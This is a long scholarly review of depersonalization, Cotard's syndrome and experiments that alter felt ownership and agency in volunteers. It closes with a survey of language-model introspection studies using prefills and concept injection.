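Ciaunica, Charlton and Farmer (2020), in *When the Window Cracks*, argue that depersonalization does affect transparency. They compare ordinary self-awareness to a clean window, which people look through without noticing the glass. A crack makes the glass visible, and in the same way patients may become aware of a background sense of themselves that they had always taken for granted. They also compare patients' reports of a split between an observing and an observed self with similar reports from people who practise Buddhist-derived meditation.

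If they are right, depersonalization is a partial test of the prediction, and Metzinger's theory passes it, because the feeling of being someone gets weaker as the self-model becomes less transparent. Another advantage of this explanation over a loss of mineness is that it applies equally well to the outside world. If the brain's model of the street also became more opaque, the street should seem dreamlike, as it does in derealization.

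But feeling unreal differs from experiencing a representation as a representation. Someone who realises they are hallucinating a book, for example, senses that their mind is producing it. Patients with depersonalization compare themselves to robots, puppets, shells and dead people, which are things rather than images or models of things. A puppet is real but has no life of its own. These comparisons fit Metzinger's other explanation better, in which parts of the body and mind drop out of the self-model. Patients also say that they and the world seem like a dream or a film, which fits opacity better. Both changes may occur, perhaps in different patients.

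It is also unclear what would make a self-model more opaque. Metzinger thinks that representations are transparent because people cannot attend to the earlier processing that produces them. The French psychiatrist Angelo Hesnard observed a century ago that patients examine their own minds intensely. Perhaps this attention makes some of the processing noticeable, although Hesnard thought that patients examined themselves because they were searching for a self they had already lost. No patient has clearly reported a fully opaque self-model, so the prediction that selfhood would then disappear altogether remains untested.

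### Cotard's syndrome

In 1880 the French neurologist Jules Cotard described a woman who said she had no brain, nerves, chest or stomach and was only skin and bones. She believed she did not need to eat and could not die a natural death. *Cotard's syndrome* is the delusion that one is dead, does not exist, or has lost one's organs. It usually occurs with severe depression or psychosis.

Patients with severe depersonalization say similar things, but qualify them with "as if". Billon uses "depersonalization" only for people without delusions, though he allows that the boundary may be vague. On his account, a nearly complete loss of mineness makes people feel dead or nonexistent, but something else would have to explain why a few of them come to believe they are. Deep depression is a plausible explanation, since a person who already feels worthless and ruined may find it easier to accept that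 they are dead than to suppose that something is wrong with how they feel.

Cotard's syndrome also doesn't establish that there can be consciousness without a self, even though these patients deny outright that they exist. A delusion can be false about the patient's experience as well as about the world. Someone who says "I am dead" is attributing a property to themselves, and Cotard's own patient said a great deal about her body.

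## Volunteers made to lose ownership or agency in experiments

Patients with anarchic hands have brain damage, many people with schizophrenia take medication, and people with depersonalization are often depressed and anxious. Any of these could affect what they say about their limbs and thoughts. If researchers can produce a similar experience in a healthy person for a few minutes, they can compare that person's reports with and without it.

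Researchers have long been able to change volunteers' sense of which limbs are their own, mainly with the rubber hand illusion. But some philosophers claim that no technique can change a healthy person's sense that the thoughts in their mind are their own. If they are right, we can learn about ownership of thoughts only from patients. Several research groups have tried to change this sense in volunteers anyway, using fake brain scanners, hypnosis and a robot.

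### A wooden hand that copies your finger

In the usual rubber hand illusion, the participant sits still while someone strokes the real hand and the rubber one, so there is no action to feel agency over. *Moving a rubber hand that feels like your own* (Kalckert and Ehrsson, 2012) added movement. Participants put their right hand in a box with a gloved wooden hand on top. A thin rod connected the two index fingers, so when the participant tapped, the wooden finger tapped too.

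The experimenters could change two things separately. They could move the rod themselves while the participant relaxed, so that both fingers still moved together but the participant wasn't causing the movement. They could also turn the wooden hand 180 degrees, into a position the participant's own hand could not plausibly be in.

Thirty-two people tried all four combinations for three minutes each. They rated statements from −3 (totally disagree) to +3 (totally agree). Some statements were about ownership, such as "I felt as if the rubber hand was my hand", and others were about agency, such as "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw".

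| Who moved the finger | Position of the wooden hand | Average ownership | Average agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Normal | 2.12 | 2.52 |
| Participant | Turned round | −0.62 | 2.20 |
| Experimenter | Normal | 1.57 | −0.61 |
| Experimenter | Turned round | −0.91 | −1.50 |

Kalckert and Ehrsson counted a group as having an experience if its average rating was +1 or more. By this standard, participants had ownership without agency when the experimenter moved a normally placed hand, and agency without ownership when they themselves moved the reversed one. This is a double dissociation within the same people. Studies of patients provide only weak evidence for such a dissociation.

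The evidence for ownership without agency adds little to the everyday case of a doctor lifting someone's arm. Like the patient, participants who have just relaxed their finger know that they aren't moving it, so their low agency ratings may be judgements rather than feelings.

Agency without ownership is the rarer finding, but participants who moved the reversed model hand still had their own hand in the box, and it presumably felt like theirs. They may have felt in control of an extra object, as a driver does of a car. Kalckert and Ehrsson distinguish agency over one's body from agency over outside objects, and found that agency and ownership ratings were correlated only when participants moved a normally placed model hand. Their experiment comes closer to a full reversal than driving a car does, because the object is a hand and directly copies the participant's finger movements. But it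 did not make anyone feel that they were moving their own hand but that it was foreign to them.

In general, the rubber hand illusion makes people feel that they own a fake hand, which is different from making them lose ownership of a real one. Kalckert and Ehrsson asked participants whether their real right hand seemed to have disappeared, but only as a control statement that they did not expect participants to agree with.

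### Does causing a movement make a hand feel more like one's own?

Ownership ratings were somewhat higher when participants moved the finger themselves (2.12 against 1.57), but later experiments suggest that who moves the finger matters much less than timing and position. In *The Onset Time of the Ownership Sensation in the Moving Rubber Hand*, Kalckert and Ehrsson (2017) tested 117 people and found that the illusion began after an average of 22.8 seconds when participants moved the finger and 23.2 seconds when the experimenter did.

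*Neural Substrates of Body Ownership and Agency during Voluntary Movement* reports a brain-imaging experiment with 30 people. Whether the two fingers moved together accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in ownership ratings, the hand's orientation about 9 per cent, and who moved the finger about 1 per cent. In *Interplay of Agency and Ownership*, Braun, Thorne and colleagues (2014) found that reported ownership depended mainly on the hand's position. Some other experiments have found a stronger illusion with active movement, and *Instant disembodiment of virtual body parts* describes the evidence as mixed.

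Gallagher holds that ownership of thoughts, in the sense his critics have in mind, ultimately depends on agency. These results suggest that ownership of limbs does not, since a hand can come to feel like one's own just as quickly when someone else moves it.

The object's appearance matters too. The 2018 review by Braun and colleagues describes an experiment in which white participants took longer to feel that a black rubber hand was theirs, and felt it less strongly. A wooden block usually doesn't produce the illusion. In another experiment, participants saw a virtual forearm being tapped in time with taps on their own arm. After 30 seconds, a cardboard box replaced the forearm, and some people continued to feel the taps on the box. The box had this effect only if they had seen the forearm first. The brain therefore seems to rely on a stored map of the body as well as on matching signals,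 although recent experience can briefly override the map.

Experiments on the whole body separate the sense of owning a body from the sense of being located in it. In the full-body illusion, people partly identify with a body they see in front of them. In another version, participants wear a headset that shows their own back, filmed from behind, while the experimenter strokes their chest and moves a stick just below the camera at the same time. Many then feel that they are sitting behind their own body. These experiments change which body seems to be theirs and where they seem to be, but participants still see the world from a point of view.

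### A stranger's voice

A voice is in some ways halfway between a limb and a thought, because people hear it from outside but use it to express their thoughts. In the *rubber voice illusion*, a person speaks and hears a stranger say the same thing at the same time. Earlier researchers found that people took the stranger's voice for an altered version of their own.

In *Rubber voice illusion exposed neural correlates of voice perception and vocal adaptation*, Welp, Hildelbrandt and colleagues (2026) tested the illusion with 60 people. Participants said a syllable and heard either their own unaltered voice, a stranger saying the same syllable, or a stranger saying a different one. They rated two statements about ownership and two about agency from −3 to +3.

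| Statement | Own voice | Stranger, same syllable | Stranger, different syllable |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was my voice" (ownership) | 2.22 | −1.02 | −1.59 |
| "It was a modified version of my voice" (ownership) | −0.41 | −0.05 | −0.75 |
| "I spoke what I heard" (agency) | 1.83 | −0.05 | −1.89 |
| "I controlled the pitch" (agency) | 1.22 | −0.23 | −0.20 |

On average, participants did not feel that the matching stranger's voice was theirs. Half agreed at least slightly that it was a modified version of their own voice, but half also agreed with this statement when they heard their own unaltered voice, so their agreement is poor evidence of an illusion.

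The ratings don't separate ownership from agency either. When the syllables matched, participants rated "I spoke what I heard" higher than "It was my voice", but the first statement was also literally true, because they had spoken the syllable they heard. They also didn't rate it above the neutral point.

Changes in participants' own pitch are better evidence that the stranger's voice affected them. The stranger's voice was higher than theirs, and when they heard it say the same syllable they were speaking, their average pitch rose from 185 to 200 hertz, or about 1.3 semitones. When the syllables differed, it rose by only 2 hertz. Welp and colleagues treat this rise as an implicit sign of ownership and agency, partly because people whose pitch rose more also agreed more strongly that they had spoken what they heard (correlations of 0.25 to 0.39, depending on how prone they were to unusual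 experiences). But these correlations combined the two stranger conditions. Hearing a matching syllable raised both pitch and agreement, so the two could be correlated even if neither depended on the other.

Brain recordings also didn't match the ratings. The N1, a brain response to sound, was smaller when people spoke than when they only listened, by 5.6 microvolts for their own voice and 5.8 for the stranger's matching voice. The brain therefore dampened both voices about equally, although participants gave them very different ownership ratings. If this dampening reflects a successful prediction, as the comparator theory holds, such a prediction isn't enough to make a voice feel like one's own. But speaking may dampen hearing in general, in which case the result is weaker evidence about prediction.

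### A fake scanner that inserts numbers

The Psychologist's *Using a cocktail of magic and fMRI, psychologists implanted thoughts* (2016) describes how Jay Olson and his colleagues at McGill University used a magic trick to simulate thought insertion. They told 60 people that a brain scanner could read and influence their thoughts. The scanner was a mock-up of the kind laboratories use for practice.

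In one task, each participant silently chose a two-digit number while the machine supposedly read their mind. A researcher pretended to write down the machine's answer, asked for the participant's number, and then revealed the same number on a clipboard. The researcher had probably written it only after hearing it, using a piece of pencil lead hidden on a false thumb tip. In the other task, the researcher used the same trick but said the machine had put the number into the participant's mind.

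Participants chose freely both times, but when they believed that the machine was influencing them, they felt less control over their choice and took longer to make it. A second experiment, which included interviews, had the same result. One person said that a number "popped in", while others felt a force or felt drawn to a number. One described a voice dragging them away from a number they already had in mind.

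This is a change in agency. A person who feels drawn to the number 47 can still regard the thought of 47 as their own, as patients do when they believe that someone is controlling their thoughts. The volunteers also had the explanation before the strange feeling, whereas Humpston and Broome think patients usually have the strange experience first and look for an explanation later. The experiment may therefore be a poor model of how thought insertion begins.

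It is also unclear how much participants felt and how much they inferred. Olson told Splinter, in *Scientists tricked people into thinking a machine implanted thoughts in their brain*, that the participants were sceptical psychology students who drew "the most reasonable conclusion possible from what we told them". That sounds like a judgement of agency, but the slower choices and the interviews suggest that some people's experience changed too. The result is harder to interpret because the researchers excluded a few participants who doubted that the machine could influence them, and these were the people least likely to go along with the story.

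Magic can also lead people to accept something foreign as their own, the opposite of thought insertion. In *Emulating future neurotechnology using magic*, Olson, Cyr and colleagues gave people manipulated feedback that supposedly came from an advanced machine. About 80 per cent gave reasons for the false results, and their attitudes shifted in the direction of the feedback, but their donations did not change.

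### Whose thought was that?

*When our thoughts are not our own* (2013) introduced the *Mind-to-Mind paradigm*, which makes it unclear who produced a particular thought and measures how often participants get this wrong. In a five-minute trial, 72 per cent of participants made at least one mistake. They made more mistakes when the thought was negative and arousing than when it was neutral.

Ratcliffe and Wilkinson's suggestion that people can experience a dreaded thought as coming from outside fits this result. But people with obsessional thoughts accept very distressing thoughts as their own, so emotion alone can't make a thought seem to come from outside. Participants in the experiment also had a reason to think that someone else might be responsible, so their mistakes may have been guesses about the source of a thought that felt ordinary.

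### Hypnosis and the Engineer

In *automatic writing*, people attribute what they write to an outside source. King's College London's *Using hypnosis to understand symptoms of disorders of thought* illustrates this with two Caravaggio paintings of Saint Matthew writing his Gospel. In one, an angel guides his hand across the page, and in the other, the angel descends to guide his thoughts. Writing requires both thinking of the words and moving the hand, so researchers can try to change the experience of one without the other.

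Walsh, Mehtab and colleagues (2014), in *Using suggestion to model different types of automatic writing*, used hypnotic suggestion to alter feelings of control and ownership in highly suggestible people as they completed sentences. Targeted suggestions produced a double dissociation between the thought and the movement for both feelings. The dissociation was not between agency and ownership. Hypnosis alone also slightly reduced control, ownership and awareness, so it isn't a neutral baseline.

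In a brain-imaging version, 18 volunteers heard the beginning of a sentence and were told under hypnosis that an "Engineer" had composed a short ending and inserted it into their mind. In other trials, they were told that the Engineer was controlling their writing hand. *The functional anatomy and connectivity of thought insertion and alien control* (2015) reports that these suggestions reduced ratings of both control and ownership. The claim that nobody can manipulate ownership of thoughts in healthy people therefore appears to be wrong.

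But the result doesn't settle whether thought insertion involves a loss of ownership beyond the loss of agency. The suggestion said that someone else had composed the sentence, and participants then rated their ownership of it from "no ownership" to "full ownership". They could easily have taken this as a question about who had composed it, in which case the ownership and control ratings both measured agency. Researchers could test this by suggesting that an ending will feel foreign even though the participant is composing it, and checking whether ownership ratings fall while control ratings stay high.

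Walsh, Oakley and colleagues, in *Brain mechanisms for loss of awareness of thought and movement*, combined the two suggestions and sometimes added that the Engineer was preventing participants from being aware of their thoughts and movements. This added suggestion sharply reduced ratings of awareness (a partial eta squared of 0.60, where 0.14 is already large). It also further reduced ratings of control (0.21) and perhaps ownership (0.18, p = 0.07), although it asked only for a loss of awareness. Participants still wrote endings averaging 2.5 words, compared with 2.8 when they wrote voluntarily, and took about 1.8 seconds to begin instead of 1.5.

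The brain scans help test Frith's hope that one mechanism could explain both delusions of control and thought insertion. Both suggestions reduced activity in the SMA, the area whose damage can cause an anarchic hand. Deeley, Walsh and colleagues had already found that when 15 hypnotised people lost the feeling of controlling their hand, the SMA became less strongly connected with other motor regions. Elsewhere in the brain the two experiences differed, with less activity in language networks during inserted thoughts and more activity in a network that includes the cerebellum and parietal lobe during alien control of the hand. *From Computation to the First-Person* describes this as the clearest result in the area. It suggests that the two experiences share part of a mechanism, at least in hypnotised volunteers.

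Researchers have also used hypnosis to imitate delusions of control in a simpler movement. *Autosuggestion* describes an experiment in which Blakemore and colleagues told hypnotised people that a pulley would lift their arm. The pulley did nothing, so the participants lifted the arm themselves. The researchers compared this with deliberate lifting and with lifting by a working pulley. The hypnotised movement is a useful imitation because people with delusions of control also make the movements that seem to come from outside.

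### A robot that touches your back

Another group of researchers used a robot to disturb people's sense of their own bodies without telling them it would affect their thoughts. Participants moved a device in front of them while the robot touched their back, either in time with their movements or after a delay. The delay makes some people feel somebody is standing behind them.

While using the robot, participants came up with some words themselves and heard others. Later, they had to say which were which. People usually remember words better if they generated them, and the researchers measured this advantage as

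self-advantage = sensitivity for generated words − sensitivity for heard words

where sensitivity is how well a person tells target words from the others. The delay reduced the advantage only in people who felt a presence behind them. In these people, then, a mismatch between movement and touch seems to have weakened the distinction between their own words and someone else's.

This experiment is the most like the rubber hand illusion of all these experiments on thoughts, because it changes sensations directly and any effect on thought comes through them. However, it measures whether people remember who produced a word, and they can forget that even if the word never felt foreign. People who felt a presence may also have differed from the others in some way that affected their memory.

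### Are volunteers only experiencing what they expect?

Participants in a rubber hand experiment can probably guess what the experimenter hopes will happen. In *Phenomenological control*, Lush (2019) found that people who respond more strongly to imaginative suggestions, such as that their arm is becoming too heavy to lift, score higher on measures of the rubber hand illusion. Phenomenological control is the ability to change one's own experience to suit a goal, often without realising it. It doesn't require hypnosis, and differences in it between people remain stable for decades.

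Volunteers influenced by suggestion aren't necessarily lying. Some may really feel that the hand is theirs because the situation seems to call for it, not because the sight and touch match. If people can really feel in control of a hand that doesn't seem theirs, then a sense of control can occur without a sense of ownership, whatever the cause. Suggestion is a more serious problem for conclusions about mechanisms, since an experiment meant to show how the brain combines sight and touch may instead show how people respond to expectations.

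Kalckert and Ehrsson's control statements were meant to catch participants who would agree with anything. Participants agreed with these statements much less than with the ownership statements. But a person who guesses that the experiment is about a hand coming to feel like their own has no reason to agree that their real hand is "turning rubbery". People could also guess that a delayed or reversed hand should feel less like theirs.

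Measures that don't rely on ratings help somewhat. When 20 of Kalckert and Ehrsson's participants closed their eyes and pointed to their hidden finger, they pointed 1.73 centimetres closer to the wooden hand than before the illusion. After movements with a half-second delay, they pointed 0.35 centimetres further away. Such small shifts would be hard to produce deliberately, but suggestion might still affect where a hand seems to be. *How participants create illusory experiences to help experimenters* covers four studies with 2,042 people and notes that phenomenological control predicts some experimental measures when researchers haven't controlled for expectations. Researchers therefore need to measure what people expect in each condition and check whether the illusion differs between conditions in ways these expectations don't predict.

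Terhune and Hedman (2017) secretly made a cursor lag while people did a movement task. Highly suggestible people performed as well as the others and judged their performance as accurately, but the lag reduced their sense of agency less than other people's. Since nobody had told them about the lag, they are unlikely to have been complying with a suggestion. People who take part in hypnosis experiments may therefore have an unusual sense of agency to begin with, so they are an imperfect model of how an ordinary person could come to disown a thought.

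Thoughts are much harder to change secretly. A researcher can secretly delay a cursor, a wooden finger or a voice because the participant can see or hear it. A silent thought gives the participant nothing to see or hear, so in most experiments on thoughts, researchers have had to tell people a story about a scanner or an Engineer.

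## Language models that accept or disown their own outputs

Researchers can write words into a language model's answer, alter the internal activity that came before those words, and then ask the model whether the words were its own. This is comparable to secretly putting a thought into a volunteer's mind, which researchers can't do.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. The model then processes the extended text, so it reads back everything it writes. The only record of who wrote the text is the markers that separate the user's part of a conversation from the assistant's. If someone else puts words in the assistant's part, which is called a *prefill*, the model receives them just as it receives its own.

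The model processes each token in dozens of layers. The resulting numbers, called *activations*, remain available when it processes later tokens. A model could therefore judge whether it had meant to write a word in two ways. It could reread the text and work out whether the word fits, or it could consult the activations from just before the word, which reflect what it was about to write. (When this section describes a model as accepting or disowning a word, it means only that the model produces text to that effect.)

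### Did you mean to say "bread"?

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) investigated which activations affect whether a model accepts or disowns its output. He tested Claude models made by Anthropic, where he works. He showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but prefilled its answer with a random word, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two models with the strongest results, typically and correctly called it an accident.

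Lindsey then added *concept injection*. He recorded the model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words, which left a pattern that roughly stands for bread. He injected this pattern into the activations while the model processed the sentence, before it reached the prefilled word. The model now accepted "bread" as intended and made up a reason for thinking of it, although it then backed away from the reason as too strange.

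Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words and counted how often the model called the word an accident. It did so less often when he injected the matching concept than when he injected an unrelated one, so the effect did not come only from disturbing the model. Injecting the matching concept after the prefilled word, while the model was reading the question about that word, had no similar effect. He also checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the injection had overwritten it.

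The injection worked best slightly over halfway through the layers. Of the nine released models he tested, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many of the others showed a smaller one.

This is quite like a comparator, because the model accepts a word as its own when the word matches a prediction it made before the word appeared. Gallagher's objection to comparators for thoughts was that predicting a thought would already be thinking it. A language model avoids this problem because it has probabilities for many possible next tokens before it writes any of them. Those probabilities also determine what it writes, much as the prediction in Lukitsch's account is itself the command.

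But the model may not have consulted an intention. Injecting "bread" while it reads a sentence could change what the sentence seems to be about, making "bread" a sensible reply. The model could then accept the word because it fits, as people do according to the self-narrative account of agency. The copying test doesn't rule this out, since a model could copy a sentence perfectly and still associate it with the wrong things. Lindsey allows for a range of possibilities between rereading the text and consulting a stored prediction.

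Either way, the model's answer corresponds to a judgement of agency. The model gave it afterwards, in reply to a question, and it was a false positive because Lindsey had chosen the word. The experiment provides no evidence that the answer was based on a feeling.

### More certain when reading its own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for a measure of self-recognition in language models that, like intentional binding in people, doesn't depend on asking. They used *entropy*, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token:

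entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over all possible tokens)

where p is the probability of each token. Suppose a model has read "I had toast with" and gives "butter" and "jam" a probability of 0.5 each. The entropy is 0.69 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats, and if the model is certain of "butter", it is zero.

Five models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all five sets of answers. Every model had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. This can't be because one model writes especially predictable text, since each model's entropy was lowest on a different set of answers.

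The gap grew with model size, from close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. The top of this range is similar to the difference between the two uncertain versions of the toast example.

The gap also depended on training. A *base model* has only learned to predict text from sources such as the web, and *post-training* turns it into an assistant. Asvin G. and Lindsey compared versions of one model, OLMo-3, saved at different stages. The base version showed essentially no gap. After training on example answers, the model showed the gap, but only when the text was in the assistant's part of the conversation. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, it showed the gap wherever the text was. It is surprising that these methods were enough to produce the gap, because neither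 trains the model on text it generates during training.

Part of the explanation is *surprise*, which is −ln p for the token that actually appears. If "butter" has a probability of 0.9 and "jam" 0.1, their surprises are 0.11 and 2.3. After an unsurprising token, the model tends to become more certain about what comes next. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the pattern for high surprise, the entropy of the model's next-token predictions rose, so this internal signal causally affects the model's certainty.

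Surprise is a prediction error, so it is the closest counterpart here to the quantity a comparator calculates. The drop in entropy is also a little like sensory attenuation, since the system responds differently to what it has produced itself. But "recognition" may be too strong. People can easily finish a sentence that uses their favourite phrases without realising that they wrote it, and a good imitation of a model's style might also lower the model's entropy. As further evidence, Asvin G. and Lindsey found that even with the format held constant, a model represented surprise and entropy very differently depending on whether the assistant's text was its own or another model's. They don't know how the model distinguishes the two.

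### Changing the record of what was asked

Post-trained models also seem to settle on a topic before they write anything. When asked 50 times to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, a post-trained model named far fewer different foods than its base version did. When researchers prefilled the start of an answer about haggis, the post-trained model stayed less certain for the rest of the answer than when the question itself was about haggis, while the base model was more certain with the prefill.

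Asvin G. and Lindsey then told Meta's post-trained model Llama-3.1-70B to answer a question and report whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. In some trials, they replaced the stored activations for the user's question with those for a related question but left the visible text unchanged.

| The answer | Stored question changed from | To | Verdict before the change | Verdict after it |
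|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose a food and wrote about it | "Think of a food" | "Describe haggis" | Not prefilled | Prefilled |
| The researchers prefilled a start about haggis | "Think of a food" | "Describe haggis" | Prefilled | Not prefilled |

They could make the model disown its own answer in all eight subject areas they tested, though in some areas they had to make the change at the right moment. They also tried to make the model accept a prefilled answer as its own, in the five areas where a short prefill reliably led to a correct verdict. The probability of the verdict "prefilled" fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

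A model that disowns an answer it has just written is a closer parallel to thought insertion than the bread experiment is. The wrong record corresponds to the faulty prediction in Frith's account, because the model's own answer no longer matched that record.

But the stored activations contain the question as well as any plan for answering it. If they contain "Describe haggis" and the answer is about pizza, the model could disown the answer because it doesn't match the question, whatever the model had planned to write. Researchers could separate these explanations by changing only the planned topic and leaving the record of the question unchanged.

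The change worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished answering, just before the verdict. The model therefore makes the comparison when it reports, rather than keeping a running record of what it wrote, much as someone who finds their front door locked concludes that they must have locked it.

This verdict also depends on a different mechanism from the drop in entropy. The researchers split the effect of the swap into a part that lay along the patterns for surprise and entropy, and a remainder. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the remainder reproduced the full effect. A model can therefore have both *implicit* recognition, shown in its certainty, and *explicit* recognition, shown in its reports, without the reports drawing on the certainty.

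The model's explicit verdict works like a judgement of agency. Its implicit signal is only a change in probabilities, so it is closer to a measurement such as the N1 than to a feeling of agency. In the rubber voice experiment, the N1 did not match what people reported. The evidence that the verdict and the signal have separate mechanisms comes from only one model and a handful of simple prompts.

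### Going back to the usual answer without noticing the change

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested newer models on everyday preferences. If a model consistently preferred indie games to blockbusters, for example, they inserted text favouring blockbusters in its reasoning, at the start of its answer or in an earlier reply. They then recorded whether the model went back to its usual preference and whether it answered "me" or "not me" when asked about the inserted text.

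Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 9 to 35 per cent of the texts that opposed its preferences, depending on where the researchers put them, and never disowned unaltered text. When the researchers prompted it more explicitly, the highest rate rose to 95 per cent, so the lower rates partly reflect how they asked.

Across models, the correlation between disowning a text and going back to the usual preference was only 0.08. The table shows how often Opus 4.5 did one without the other.

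| Where the inserted text was | Went back to its preference but answered "me" | Answered "not me" but went along with the text |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier reply | 28% | 4% |
| Its reasoning | 25% | 11% |
| The start of its answer | 12% | 28% |

Disowning the text and returning to the usual answer therefore each occur without the other. Changes of style mainly affected whether models disowned the text, while a conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. But a model may return to indie games because it has a stable tendency to choose them, without detecting that someone else wrote the earlier text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from behaviour alone which of these is happening.

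Models also used unreliable clues to authorship. In transcripts of coding work, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successes. Opus 4.5 mentioned hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by accident, and removing the tags changed how often it disowned text. People judge their own actions in a similar way when they have to rely on circumstances. When the researchers replaced one of the assistant's turns and only asked the model to continue, models almost never remarked on the change. Patients with thought insertion, by contrast, raise the question of whose thought it is without being prompted by an interviewer.

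### Noticing that something was injected, but not what

In another experiment, Lindsey told models that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't have relied on noticing that it was writing about, say, oceans. In one failed trial, it denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

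In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) asked whether noticing an injected concept and naming it are the same ability. They injected 821 concepts into two large models with publicly available weights. The rates depended on which layer they chose.

| Model | Detected an injection | Named it correctly | Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
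| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 21.3% |

The models' wrong guesses were common, concrete words. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, these guesses should have been related to it, such as "river" for "ocean". Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its response, while correct ones often came later. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, it detected nearly as many injections but mentioned the right concept much less often. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

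The injection evidently also made Qwen readier to agree with strange suggestions, so not every "yes" was a detection. With one of the settings that worked well, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands in 29 per cent of trials. In 16.3 per cent of coherent trials, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still reported injected thoughts more often than it agreed with either of these suggestions.

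This two-step process is similar to explanationist accounts of thought insertion, in which patients first notice something odd and then look for an explanation. However, the patient who thought "Kill God" knew exactly what the thought was and had to explain where it came from. The experimenters had already told the models where an injected thought would come from, but the models had trouble identifying what it was.

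Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Google's Gemma3-27B detects injected concepts. By default, some components in the later layers push the model to answer "no". Many components in earlier layers each respond weakly to an injection, and together they suppress those later components. Naming the concept relies on largely separate components in later layers. These findings from inside a model support Lederman and Mahowald's distinction.

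The ability to detect injections depends on post-training, as the drop in entropy does. Gemma's base version claimed to detect an injection in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. Post-training also seems to teach models to deny having thoughts, which makes them report fewer of the injections they could detect. When the researchers removed the activation pattern responsible for refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false claims rose from zero to 7.3 per cent.

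Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar gap between what a model reports and what its layers contain. They injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during the first exchange of a conversation and stopped the injection before asking about it, so the model could detect it only from stored activations. The model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.3 per cent after an injection and 0.2 per cent without one. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier activations, these figures rose to 39.9 and 0.8 per cent. The signal of the injection was stronger a few layers before the output and faded in the last two or three layers.

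This model could also pick out some injected concepts from a list of nine. With the most favourable prompt, it identified "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time, but it never identified "cats" or "bread". This looks like evidence that models can know what was injected, but Lederman and Mahowald answer that a trace of the concept can persist and influence a choice without the model recognising it as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. In their model, prompts that improved detection also tended to improve naming, but the researchers found no significant relation in two larger models.

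### How far to trust a model's reports

A model that reports an injection may only be responding to something unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in Lindsey's test, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain topic. Two open models that had passed Lindsey's test often classified these trials as injections too. When the models could choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, they couldn't reliably tell the first two apart.

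Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in a strong sense requires a model to represent its own states as states. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number got too large could detect injections without representing states in this way. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an internal change counts as introspective access, provided the report depends on the change, gets its information internally and isn't just a direct translation of the change into an answer. This part of the disagreement is about how to define introspection.

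Failing to tell the two kinds of interference apart matters more for agency, because judging who produced something requires judging where it came from. The comparator in people has the same limitation, since an error doesn't indicate who is responsible.

Models can also fail to report a state that affects them. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a "pain" state that changed models' behaviour and that they could still detect where the answer formed. They could also train a model to name the state without error. Without such training, however, models reported it no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. A model's failure to report a state is therefore poor evidence that the state is absent.

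Training might improve such reports. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, notes that models never observe their internal states during training, so they have little chance to learn to describe them. He trained models to report facts that researchers can check, such as which of many specialised subnetworks had processed a given word. This ability resembles sensing the position of one's arm, and he treats it as separate from introspection.

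There is also evidence that models know things about themselves that outsiders can't easily learn. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same behaviour did. But a model's opinions about grammar matched the probabilities it assigned to sentences no better than other models' opinions did. The review calls the evidence mixed.

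### Where the likeness to people ends

The comparator in people works with noisy feedback from the body, whereas a language model gets its own tokens back exactly as the software picked them. Surprise alone still can't establish who wrote a word, because the software often picks at random according to the probabilities and can choose a token the model considered unlikely. The model can also correctly predict words that someone else wrote.

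The experiments also show only what causes a model to give a certain answer. When Lindsey injected the concept of dust, Opus 4.1 described a sense of dust that felt "artificially prominent". He could check that the model had detected an injection and named it correctly, but not that anything felt prominent. The model was trained on much human writing about inner experience, so it could produce such a description without having any experience itself. Lindsey leaves open whether models have subjective experience. These results therefore give no evidence of for-me-ness or a feeling of agency, even where the mechanism resembles one proposed for people.

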